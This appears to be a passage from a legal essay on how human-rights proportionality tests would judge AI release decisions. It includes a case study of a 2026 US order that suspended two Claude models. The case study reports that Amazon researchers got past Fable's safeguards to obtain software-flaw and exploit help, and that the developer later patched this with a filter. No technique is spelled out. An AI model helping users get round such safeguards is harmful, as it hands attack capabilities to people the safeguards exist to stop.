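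The victims do not always have to be identifiable in advance. *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017) concerned the 2004 terrorist attack on a school in Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. The Russian authorities had learned days earlier that terrorists were planning an attack in the area around the start of the school year. The court found that the authorities had breached their duty to prevent it, although they could not have known who the victims would be. When an AI model is released, a government normally has no such information about the place, the date or the attackers.

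*Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, another European Court of Human Rights judgment, from 2004, concerned a dangerous activity with no attacker. Families had built homes without permission beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. A 1991 report warned that the tip broke the regulations and exposed the residents to several hazards. In April 1993 a methane explosion caused a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's relatives (Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*).

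The court found a violation of the right to life. The authorities had known about the danger, had let people keep living there, and could have installed a gas-extraction system at reasonable cost. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court held that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", and applies even more strongly to dangerous industries.

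This reasoning could apply to a private AI laboratory. If a government institute found that a model gave amateurs serious help with a virus, its finding would resemble the 1991 warning. But an inspector at the tip could see which houses were in danger, and the methane would explode whether or not anyone intended harm. A model's parameters would cause this kind of harm only if somebody decided to misuse them, and the victims could live anywhere.

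### Older women in Switzerland and buried waste in Italy

A person can complain to the Strasbourg court only as a victim, which means the state's conduct must affect them directly. The court does not allow an *actio popularis*, a case that anyone may bring on behalf of the public. The victim requirement is hard to apply when a danger affects everybody.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association of more than 2,000 others complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little against climate change, and that heatwaves are particularly dangerous at their age. The court agreed that Switzerland had failed, among other things by not setting a limit on its total future emissions. It found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, according to its press release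 *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

The association won this case, but the court held that the four women did not count as victims. To qualify, an individual must show unusually intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The court set this threshold especially high because otherwise almost anyone could sue. An association may bring a complaint if it is lawfully established, works on the issue and can genuinely represent the people affected. It does not have to prove that any of its members would qualify as a victim. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes the opening for associations but argues that the judgment effectively shuts individuals out.

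Like climate change, AI misuse is a danger that crosses borders and that no state can remove alone, and most of the possible harm lies in the future. But climate scientists can measure emissions and attribute a share of them to a state such as Switzerland, and people are already dying in heatwaves. Governments have also agreed on a temperature target against which a court can judge their laws, while there is no comparable target for catastrophic misuse.

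An association of people worried about AI would probably lack standing, because the European Court of Human Rights confined its generous rule on associations to climate change in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case was about the "Land of Fires", an area of 90 municipalities and 2.9 million people near Naples and Caserta. For decades criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous. In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported on the dumping and on rising cancer deaths. The following year a member of one of the criminal groups described the system to parliament, but the state kept his statements secret until 2013.

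Italy argued that science had not established a causal link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness. The court held that residents did not have to prove one. Having lived for years in places that Italy itself had listed as polluted was enough to show a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk. The court also accepted that the risk was imminent, because the pollution was continuous and residents could not avoid it. Scientific doubt did not cancel the duty to protect them, because that duty included investigating the danger, and a state could otherwise escape it by not investigating.

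The court found that Italy had violated the residents' right to life by responding too slowly and without a coordinated plan. This was its first such finding in a case about environmental pollution, according to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025). The court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

*Cannavacciuolo* is closer to AI misuse than the climate case, because private criminals caused the danger and nobody could say whom it would kill. Its reasoning about investigation applies well to AI, since a government that never tested the models on its market could not convincingly claim that it knew of no danger. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues more generally that whether a state "ought to have known" depends partly on how heavy a burden the duty would impose.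 Testing a few frontier models each year is a light burden compared with mapping thousands of illegal dumps.

But the Italian applicants could prove their exposure with an address, and the court turned away those who lacked evidence that they or their relatives had lived in the affected area. An address would not single out a complainant in this way when a virus could reach anyone. A complainant could argue that an open-weight model, once released, is like the waste in being always present and impossible to avoid. The government would answer that waste poisons the soil by itself, whereas the model endangers someone only if an attacker uses it. The court understands "imminent" to include closeness in space and time, so I expect the government would win unless it had information about an actual plot.

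A complainant would also face two obstacles unrelated to the nature of the risk. First, the EU has not joined the Convention, so the complainant would have to sue a member state even though the AI Office holds the relevant powers. Second, states owe these duties mainly to people on their own territory. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court dismissed a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against 33 countries, partly because 32 of those countries had no jurisdiction over them.

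### The least a state must do

German courts are more willing than EU courts to hear complaints from people who share a danger with everyone else. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, complainants including children, coastal residents, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal objected that Germany's Climate Change Act allowed too many emissions. The court let them bring their complaints and held that a person can be individually affected even if very many others are too. The judges contrasted this with EU law, where the *Plaumann* test requires a decision to single out the claimant. People not yet born have no rights that anyone can assert for them in court, although the state owes future generations a general duty of protection.

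The complainants had standing, but their argument about protection failed. Under German law, a state breaches its duty to protect life only if it takes no precautions at all, or if its measures are manifestly unsuitable, completely inadequate or fall significantly short of the required goal. German lawyers call this rule the *Untermaßverbot*, the ban on doing too little. The Climate Change Act satisfied it because Germany had committed to climate neutrality, was reducing emissions in steps and could adapt its cities and rivers to a warmer climate.

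The ban on doing too little sets a minimum, and the proportionality test sets a maximum. The legislature may choose freely between the two. In the earlier example of the model with dangerous knowledge of viruses, 100 attackers a year would get serious help without safeguards, ten with a biology filter and one if the developer withheld the model. A state that knew this and required no safeguards would probably fall below the minimum. If a ban on release went too far, the provider could have it annulled. But people who feared an attack could not demand such a ban, because the filter already gives them the protection that the constitution requires. Each side can therefore enforce only one limit, and courts review the provider's limit in much more detail.

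Whether protection falls "significantly short" also depends on the goal it is meant to reach. In the climate case, the German judges could use the temperature limit that parliament had adopted. A German judge in a case about AI models would have no such figure. Much of the relevant law also comes from the EU, and this would restrict what a German court could order.

The complainants living in Germany did win on another ground. The Climate Change Act allowed so many emissions before 2030 that little of the country's carbon budget might be left afterwards. Because the constitution requires Germany to become climate neutral eventually, future governments might then have to restrict travel, heating and industry drastically. The court held that the Act's permission to emit already had an effect similar to an interference with the complainants' later freedom, because the emissions could not be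 reversed. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the reductions after 2030.

The court turned a danger shared by everyone into a future restriction on each complainant's own freedom, so it could apply the proportionality test. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* describes this as an attempt to get around the limits of protective duties.

Opponents of an open-weight release could try the same argument. Suppose a model makes it much easier to produce viruses and thousands of people download it. A later government might respond by monitoring private laboratories, tracking equipment purchases and reading conversations with chatbots. The release would then have reduced people's freedom as well as their safety. This is a weak legal claim, because every tonne of carbon emitted now reduces a known budget, while the later restrictions on biology are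 only a prediction. A regulator could still consider it when balancing, since leaving a model unrestricted may not preserve the most freedom.

### Passengers on a hijacked aircraft

Restricting a model may save some people from an attack but deprive others of a treatment they need. German law limits such trade-offs between lives, and the main authority is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on the Aviation Security Act.

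After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this provision void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, and because it would let the state kill innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground. The state would be treating the passengers and crew as mere objects in a rescue operation, which violates their human dignity.

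The court rejected each of the replies from the government's supporters. It held that passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, and do not become part of the weapon by sitting inside it. Their lives have the same protection even if they will soon die anyway, and officials on the ground can seldom be sure what is happening on board. The state has a duty to protect the people below, but only by constitutional means. The court left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself.

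Where only the attackers were on board, the court applied the ordinary proportionality test and reached a different result. Saving lives was a legitimate aim, shooting could achieve it, no milder measure was equally effective, and the attackers could avoid death at any time by giving up their plan.

The judgment does not always forbid a German authority to compare the people whom a restriction saves with those whose lives it costs. Lepsius, in an article on the judgment, summarises it as a ban on deliberately causing the death of innocent people. An official who withholds or permits an AI model does not kill anyone. When the official decides, no one is in the position of the passengers, whose lives the state would have chosen to end.

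In the judgment, the judges treated risk differently from deliberate killing. Debris from an aircraft carrying only attackers could hit people on the ground. The judges did not treat this danger as a reason to strike down the power to shoot down such an aircraft, and left it to be considered in each case. The state also accepts risks to innocent people when it builds a motorway or licenses a power station, and in *Kalkar* the same court required citizens to bear a residual risk.

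Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made a similar distinction in 2017. It said that a car's software must not offset one potential victim against another in an unavoidable accident, or choose between people by age or sex. But it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justified, because this does not sacrifice any particular person.

The judgment could still matter in a few cases. Suppose a regulator wants to recall a model that a hospital is using to keep 20 named patients alive. Cutting off their treatment is much closer to shooting down the plane than failing to develop a future drug is. The regulator should look for an exemption for the hospital before it compares the 20 patients with the people a recall might save. It would also struggle to justify a calculation that gives less weight to the old or the sick, given what the judges said about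 passengers with only minutes to live.

### Identified and statistical lives

Philosophers and economists have also debated this difference. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will gladly send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but hardly notice if lower taxes lead to worse hospitals and a few more deaths that nobody can trace. The girl is an identified life, while the patients who die in the worse hospitals are statistical lives, people whom a policy will save or kill although no one can say who they are.

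This preference can be defended by comparing people's claims one at a time. That is a better explanation than simple bias, even though every statistical victim turns out to be a particular person with a family. Suppose that a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or buy equipment that will prevent two deaths among 1,000 miners over the next decade. The trapped miner faces almost certain death, while the equipment would lower each of the other miners' risk by only 0.2 percentage points. The trapped miner therefore has by far the strongest individual claim, although comparing totals favours the equipment, which would save two lives instead of one.

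The provider is the most clearly identified party in a release decision, but it stands to lose only money. A patient who will die this year without a new treatment has a much stronger claim to special concern. The patient's position is still not quite the same as the trapped miner's, because nobody can be sure that the model would lead to a treatment in time.

### Whether many small risks add up

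The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and that people's objections must be considered one by one. He imagines a television technician who is trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they must do so however large the audience is, because no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as the technician's pain.

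Comparing complaints one person at a time supports people who think that the convenience of a million chatbot users can never outweigh a death. But the same method can also work against the people at risk. Suppose a release gives each of 400 million people a one in a million risk of death, about the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres. If a small risk justifies only a small complaint, and complaints do not add up, none of those people has a strong complaint against the release. A provider that would lose its whole business if the release were blocked has a stronger complaint than any of them, so the method favours the provider.

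Scanlon's followers disagree about how to avoid this. Some would judge each person's complaint by the risk they face beforehand (the *ex ante* view). This explains why society may build roads, since each person gains much more from them than they lose from the small risk. But it also seems to permit forcing one citizen, chosen by lottery, to undergo a fatal medical experiment, because if the experiment saves enough lives, everyone has a better chance of survival before the draw.

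Others look at how badly someone will actually end up, which is the *ex post* view. It rules out the experiment, because the person chosen will die and so has an overwhelming complaint. But a strict version would also rule out roads and aeroplanes, because they are almost certain to kill somebody.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought it was clearly a mistake to ignore tiny chances when they affect many people or occur many times. If the world had many nuclear reactors, each with many parts that had a one in a million daily chance of causing a catastrophe, and engineers ignored those chances, there would soon be a catastrophe. Developers could make the same mistake if each dismissed the small risk from its own release.

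A compromise called partial aggregation lets claims add up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many lost limbs might outweigh one death on this view, but no number of headaches could. This fits release decisions quite well. Deaths from disease that a model would help to prevent could be weighed against deaths from an attack, while minor convenience to other users would not count. But each person's *risk* of death may itself be too small to count. Whoever uses the method has to decide whether to consider that tiny risk or the death that may result, which is again the dispute between *ex ante* and *ex post*.

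European law already adds risks together when the state restricts somebody. "Public safety" is a legitimate aim because the state may act for the whole population, without finding one person whose fear outweighs the provider's loss. The law is much less ready to add risks together when a member of that population asks a court for protection. This difference is defensible because voters can remove a government that misjudges a shared danger, while a single company that a government treats unfairly may have only the courts. But it works badly for people who cannot vote in the country that allows the release.

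### Whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Most people feel that the man has wronged his neighbour, but philosophers find it hard to say what the neighbour has lost.

Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because a greater chance of injury makes a person worse off even if the injury never happens. Stephen Perry objects that if the injury never happens, the risk leaves nobody worse off. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk wrongs people by reducing their autonomy. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if the walker misses the trap. This argument fits traps better than AI models, since a developer in California who publishes a model's parameters does not take any safe path away from a person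 in Lisbon. But if the release raised the risk of an epidemic enough, crowds and public transport might no longer be safe options.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more practical test. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair system that also benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. An AI model's benefits and dangers are less evenly shared. A farmer without internet access could die in an engineered epidemic and may have gained nothing from the model. The provider has a stronger case if it can point to benefits that reach such people, such as a cheap vaccine.

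A provider can be responsible for imposing a risk even if an attacker has to act before anyone is harmed. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground has done wrong, even if a child has to pick it up before anyone is hurt. How much blame falls on the provider should depend on how foreseeable the misuse was and how easily the provider could have prevented it. Most people would also blame a company less for releasing a useful tool with good safeguards than they would blame someone for leaving the gun.

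In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Strasbourg court partly recognised exposure to a risk as a wrong in itself. It allowed surviving residents to complain that Italy had violated their right to life, even though they could not prove that the waste had made them ill. But Italy had neglected a known danger for years, and the court did not hold that everyone who creates a small risk violates the rights of everyone exposed to it.

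### Four hundred deaths, separately or together

If each of 400 million people faces a one in a million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 400. Very different dangers can produce the same figure, as these three yearly risks show.

| What could happen in a year | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person independently has a one in a million chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | Practically certain |
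| A one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 400,000 people at random | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A one in a million chance of an attack that kills all 400 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When the deaths are independent, the total hardly varies, and in about 95 years out of 100 it will lie between 360 and 440. With either kind of attack, nobody dies in a typical year, and no year's total is near the average of 400.

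On the *ex ante* view, these dangers are equivalent because every person faces the same risk in each case. A supporter of the *ex post* view would probably object most to the independent deaths, since somebody is certain to die and to have a complaint. Most people are more afraid of the attack that kills everyone. As discussed earlier in the balancing, giving such an attack extra weight simply because it is a catastrophe means accepting more deaths on average. There are other reasons to treat it more strictly that do not assume a death is worse when others die too.

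One difference is that regulators can learn from deaths that occur independently. If a medicine killed 400 people a year, doctors would notice, and the authority could change the dose or withdraw the drug. But regulators would learn very little about the yearly risk of an attack from a decade without one, because such a decade has a probability of 99.0 per cent if the risk is one in 1,000 and 99.9 per cent if it is one in 10,000.

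Compensation also works only when deaths happen separately. To pay 2 million euros to each bereaved family for 400 separate deaths a year, an insurer would need 800 million euros annually, or two euros from each of the 400 million people. The attack that kills 400,000 would cost 800 billion euros at once, as much as the insurer collects in 1,000 years. No AI developer could pay that, so the threat of being sued afterwards gives it too little reason to be careful. If everyone dies, nobody is left to compensate or to sue. The law therefore has to work before a catastrophe, when potential victims find it hardest to get into court.

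Fairness can be a reason to prefer a risk that everyone dies together to the certainty that some people die. Suppose that two people live on an island, and that one danger will kill exactly one of them while another has an even chance of killing both or neither. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of survival in both cases. Somebody who cares about equality might prefer the second danger, because the islanders would share the same fate. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this concern for equality conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Few people would want a regulator to prefer the destruction of a whole population for this reason, but the conflict shows that an aversion to catastrophes does not follow from fairness alone.

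If a catastrophe kills everyone on Earth, the people who would have lived later will never be born. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, because only extinction ends human history. A German court could acknowledge this loss through the state's duty to future generations, but those generations could not bring the case themselves.

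## How would the test judge the June 2026 US order against two Claude models?

The proportionality test does not bind the United States government, and no American court would apply it to the order that took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline in June 2026. Applying the test's four stages to the order is therefore only an exercise, but a useful one because the decision was real and both sides argued about it in public. Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model that the public already used. The exercise is to judge the order as if a European government had sent it, on the same evidence, to a company on its own territory.

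### From 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

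On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available again from 1 July with an extra filter, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government gave very little explanation for the order. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what about the models created this risk. The public learned of the letter's contents only because journalists obtained copies.

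The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on social media that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, one of its biggest investors, had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw.

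Other details come only from unnamed people. Amazon's chief executive mentioned the problem to officials on 11 June, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act the next day (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company. The government never disclosed its evidence for that suspicion or the results of its own tests.

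### A doubtful legal basis and a proper aim

A European court would check the order's legal basis before applying the four stages of the test, and the order might fail there. Lutnick relied on export law, but a customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he applied it to foreigners everywhere. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

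In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's theory at least plausible. Export law covers information people need to use controlled items, and some of Fable's answers might qualify. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that he is right.

The aim of keeping hacking tools from hostile intelligence services then passes easily, and it is narrow enough to test. Officials also gave other aims. One said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Buying time for defenders is a proper aim too. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on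 latest AI models* (2026), but punishing a company for its attitude is not a proper aim.

Some critics suspected that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated after the order. In *Merabishvili v Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that if a state has both a proper and an improper purpose, the outcome depends on which one predominates.

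On the public evidence, security concerns probably motivated the order. The government lifted it within three weeks, once its technical agencies were satisfied, which would be unlikely if the aim were to punish Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). But that request came after the Anthropic order, so the government may have made it to look consistent.

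### Did a rule about nationality suit the aim?

The order covered British hospitals and Anthropic's own engineers, while an American criminal could have kept access. European judges have condemned a similar mismatch. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. In the *Belmarsh* case (2004), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found this disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects who posed the same kind of threat stayed free and a foreign suspect could leave and continue plotting abroad.

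The US government has a better answer here than Britain had. It was worried in particular about foreign intelligence services, which can work through companies and individuals in friendly countries. A rule limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade, especially as Anthropic already prohibited access from within China.

But a spy can lie about nationality as easily as about location. Anthropic could not reliably check either, so the order served its purpose only because the company could not obey it as written and shut the models down for everyone. Lutnick seems to have expected this. When Amodei told him that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A European court would therefore treat the total shutdown as the real measure. It would find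 the shutdown suitable, since spies cannot use a model that is offline, but the government would then have to justify the loss to Americans as well.

Anthropic's main objection was that rival models had the same weakness. In its tests, several less capable models found the flaws that Fable had found, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could show how to exploit the flaw in question. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence gained nothing from this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

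An administration official replied that other models did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level of ability. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had obtained with what rival models could produce, while the government compared the abilities that the safeguards might be holding back. The same weakness in a safeguard is more serious in a more capable model, even if the person who found it obtained only something minor.

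This gives the government a reason for treating one company differently, which the British Treasury lacked in *Bank Mellat*. Whether the reason is true depends on which of the model's abilities the technique unlocked. *Fox Business* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government does not have to win this dispute at the suitability stage, because the order only has to make a plausible contribution to its aim.

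### Could Anthropic have repaired the safeguards with the models online?

Anthropic would argue at the necessity stage that a repair was milder than a shutdown and would have worked as well, but a German court that insists on equal effectiveness would reject that argument. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the company did not have it on 12 June. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. If Fable had stayed online, anyone who knew the technique could have used it until the filter was ready.

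Anthropic could have offered a quicker option, which was to send every request about software security, or even about computer code, to the weaker Opus 4.8 for two weeks and leave Fable running for everything else. It already sent risky requests to Opus 4.8. The government could reasonably have doubted this option too, because it relies on a filter to recognise the subject of a request, and Amazon's researchers had just got past one.

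The government can make a strong case that a short suspension of Fable was the mildest reliable step. Its officials had received a warning from a company that knew the model well and had money invested in its success. The National Security Agency reviewed the findings before the order, according to Digital Today. Officials could not repair the model themselves, and each day it stayed online, a foreign laboratory might have collected its answers to train a copy that nobody could recall. They first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and, by their account, spent hours trying to persuade the company before using their legal powers. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public without strong safeguards. If the government believed those warnings, it had good reason to act when a safeguard seemed to fail.

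A source close to Anthropic gave Fox Business a different account, saying that officials gave no details in the first call, only asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The disagreement matters because a voluntary repair was the obvious milder measure. The government had little choice if Amodei turned down a repair, but it never really tried that option if he asked what the problem was and got no answer. A court would want notes of the calls to determine which account is correct.

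The order did more than suspend Fable, and most of what it added is hard to defend. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but Mythos users were vetted organisations that already had fewer safeguards, with Anthropic's permission. The weakness in Fable was therefore no reason to take Mythos away from them. The government may have had a separate worry about who those users were. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved, and the government suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. But removing one customer is much milder than removing all of them, and according to Herrera and Nolan, a source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request weeks before the order.

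The government's second letter supports this criticism. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos for the organisations on his list and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He explained that Anthropic had made significant progress and that suitable safeguards were now in place. The second letter shows that officials could write a narrower rule, but it does not prove that they were wrong on 12 June, because a court has to judge the first letter by what they knew when they sent it.

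The second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. The repair doesn't explain why they had to wait two weeks, and some of them may have been the people best able to make the repair. Rozenshtein warned of this risk three days after the order.

Finally, Lutnick imposed the rule "until further notice". An official was already talking about a few weeks, so the government could have set an end date, with the option of extending it. A 21-day suspension would have protected people just as well for those 21 days and would have forced officials to review the evidence again.

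A European court that reviewed the order strictly would therefore probably uphold a temporary shutdown of Fable but annul the ban on Mythos for vetted users, the ban on Anthropic's staff, and the order's indefinite duration. A court that deferred to the government on national security, as the dissenters in *Bank Mellat* did, might uphold the whole order.

### Eighteen days of lost access against an unknown danger

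Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them lost little, because they had had access for only three days, were without it for about 18, and could still use every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8. The loss was heavier for organisations that had begun to rely on Fable. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it before it disappeared.

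Anthropic had more to lose. It had recently been valued at $965 billion and had just filed confidentially to go public, and the order made investors wonder whether the government might switch off its best product again. The fix also had a lasting drawback, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Cyber defenders had been using Mythos to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Taking it from them increased the danger that the order was supposed to reduce, so a court should subtract this harm from the order's security benefit.

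Judging the suspension also requires an estimate of how much it lowered the risk of an attack, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 100 million people lost Fable for 18 days, and that each would have paid 10 cents a day to use it instead of Opus 4.8. Their total loss would be 100,000,000 × 0.10 × 18 = 180 million dollars. Suppose also that a major attack on a payment network would cost 50 billion dollars. The suspension would then have been worth its cost to users if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than 180 million ÷ 50 billion = 0.36 percentage points, or about one in 280.

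If the technique gave attackers only what they could already get from Kimi K2.7, the suspension barely lowered that chance and was disproportionate. If the technique opened Mythos's full abilities to anyone with an account, the government could argue that an 18-day suspension lowered the chance by one in 280, though that would still be a bold claim. Any lives at risk would lower the threshold. Changing the invented figures also moves the threshold, but only the tests can show how far the technique reached, and the government has not released them.

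### What secret reasons do to a court's review

The government had good reason to keep some details from the public, because publishing a working method for getting past Fable's safeguards would have given it to attackers. That reason does not justify withholding the details from a judge or from the company that had to make the repair. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had received only verbal evidence and had to guess which report the order was based on.

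European courts have dealt with secret evidence mostly in terrorism cases. *Kadi II* (2013) concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of financing terrorism. The Court of Justice held that the authority must show that at least one of its reasons is well founded, and that the person does not have to disprove them. The authority may withhold evidence from the person for security reasons, but it must let the judges see it. If it refuses, they decide on the disclosed material alone. In *ZZ*, a few weeks earlier, the court had held that Britain must tell a man it refused to admit at least the essence of the grounds against him.

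Under these rules, a government that produced nothing beyond Lutnick's letter would lose. Foreign intelligence services might use any frontier model, so that risk cannot justify an order against Fable alone without evidence about Fable. The government might well win if it showed the judges its test results in a closed hearing.

Anthropic could defend itself fairly well against the concern about safeguards, because it guessed correctly which report was involved. If the suspicion about a China-linked group was one of the real reasons, Anthropic could not answer it. The company might have had a simple explanation, or it might have been able to find the account and close it. Keeping a suspicion secret also makes it harder for the decision-maker to find out if it is mistaken.

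Because of the secrecy, outsiders have only second-hand accounts, and both sides cite the same agency, CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI had found the company's first changes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since a very strong safeguard may still have one important weakness, but outsiders can't tell without CAISI's report.

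The government did not make up for this with careful checks of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because letters of this kind do not require it (S&P Global, 2026). If neither a court nor a second department examines the reasons, the public has to trust the officials who acted.

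### Testing Anthropic's decision to release Fable

Anthropic made the first important decision on 9 June, when it released Fable to the public. If the test applies to that release, the company itself must justify it at each of the four stages. Its aim was to make the model widely available while withholding its dangerous abilities. Leaving aside the company's income, that is a legitimate aim, and a public release clearly serves it.

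The necessity stage concerns whether a more cautious release would have brought the same benefits. Anthropic had already taken substantial precautions. It doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch and kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks. The American and British governments, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and none found a method that worked across a wide range of dangerous tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch.

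Even so, Amazon's researchers found a weakness within about two days. This suggests a milder option, in which Anthropic could have opened Fable to a few hundred large customers for two weeks, asked them to attack it, and then released it to the public. The public would have waited two weeks for a model they had never used, instead of losing it for longer after some of them had begun to depend on it.

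Anthropic would reply that no amount of testing finds everything. It had said at launch that people would probably find some ways past the safeguards, and it had planned for this with monitoring and quick fixes. If Amazon's finding was as minor as Anthropic says, a two-week delay would have achieved very little. The release was also reversible in the most important respect, since Anthropic took the model offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, though it could not take back answers users had already received.

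The balance again depends on how much Fable added to what attackers could already do. On the public evidence, I think the release passes, although a staged launch would have been better. I rely heavily on the company's own account for this conclusion, and the test results needed to judge whether the order was proportionate could also overturn this conclusion.

### Where the stages decided something

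The necessity stage separated good reasons from bad ones most clearly, without any secret evidence. The government's warning about a failed safeguard supported a pause for Fable, but not taking Mythos from vetted defenders or locking out Anthropic's own engineers. A judge could see this by comparing Lutnick's letters of 12 and 26 June. The suitability stage was less decisive, but it showed that a rule about foreigners in practice banned everyone.

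Two factual questions remained open. The first is whether Amodei refused to repair the model, which affects whether the order was a last resort. The second is what an attacker could have done with Amazon's technique that was impossible with models already available, and the answer decides the balance.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun to draft a common scale for such weaknesses. Its four proposed criteria are how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily people can find the technique. A score on the first criterion, checked by someone other than the developer, would have supplied most of what the balancing stage lacked in June. The government may need such a score again, because when Lutnick lifted the controls he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances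 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

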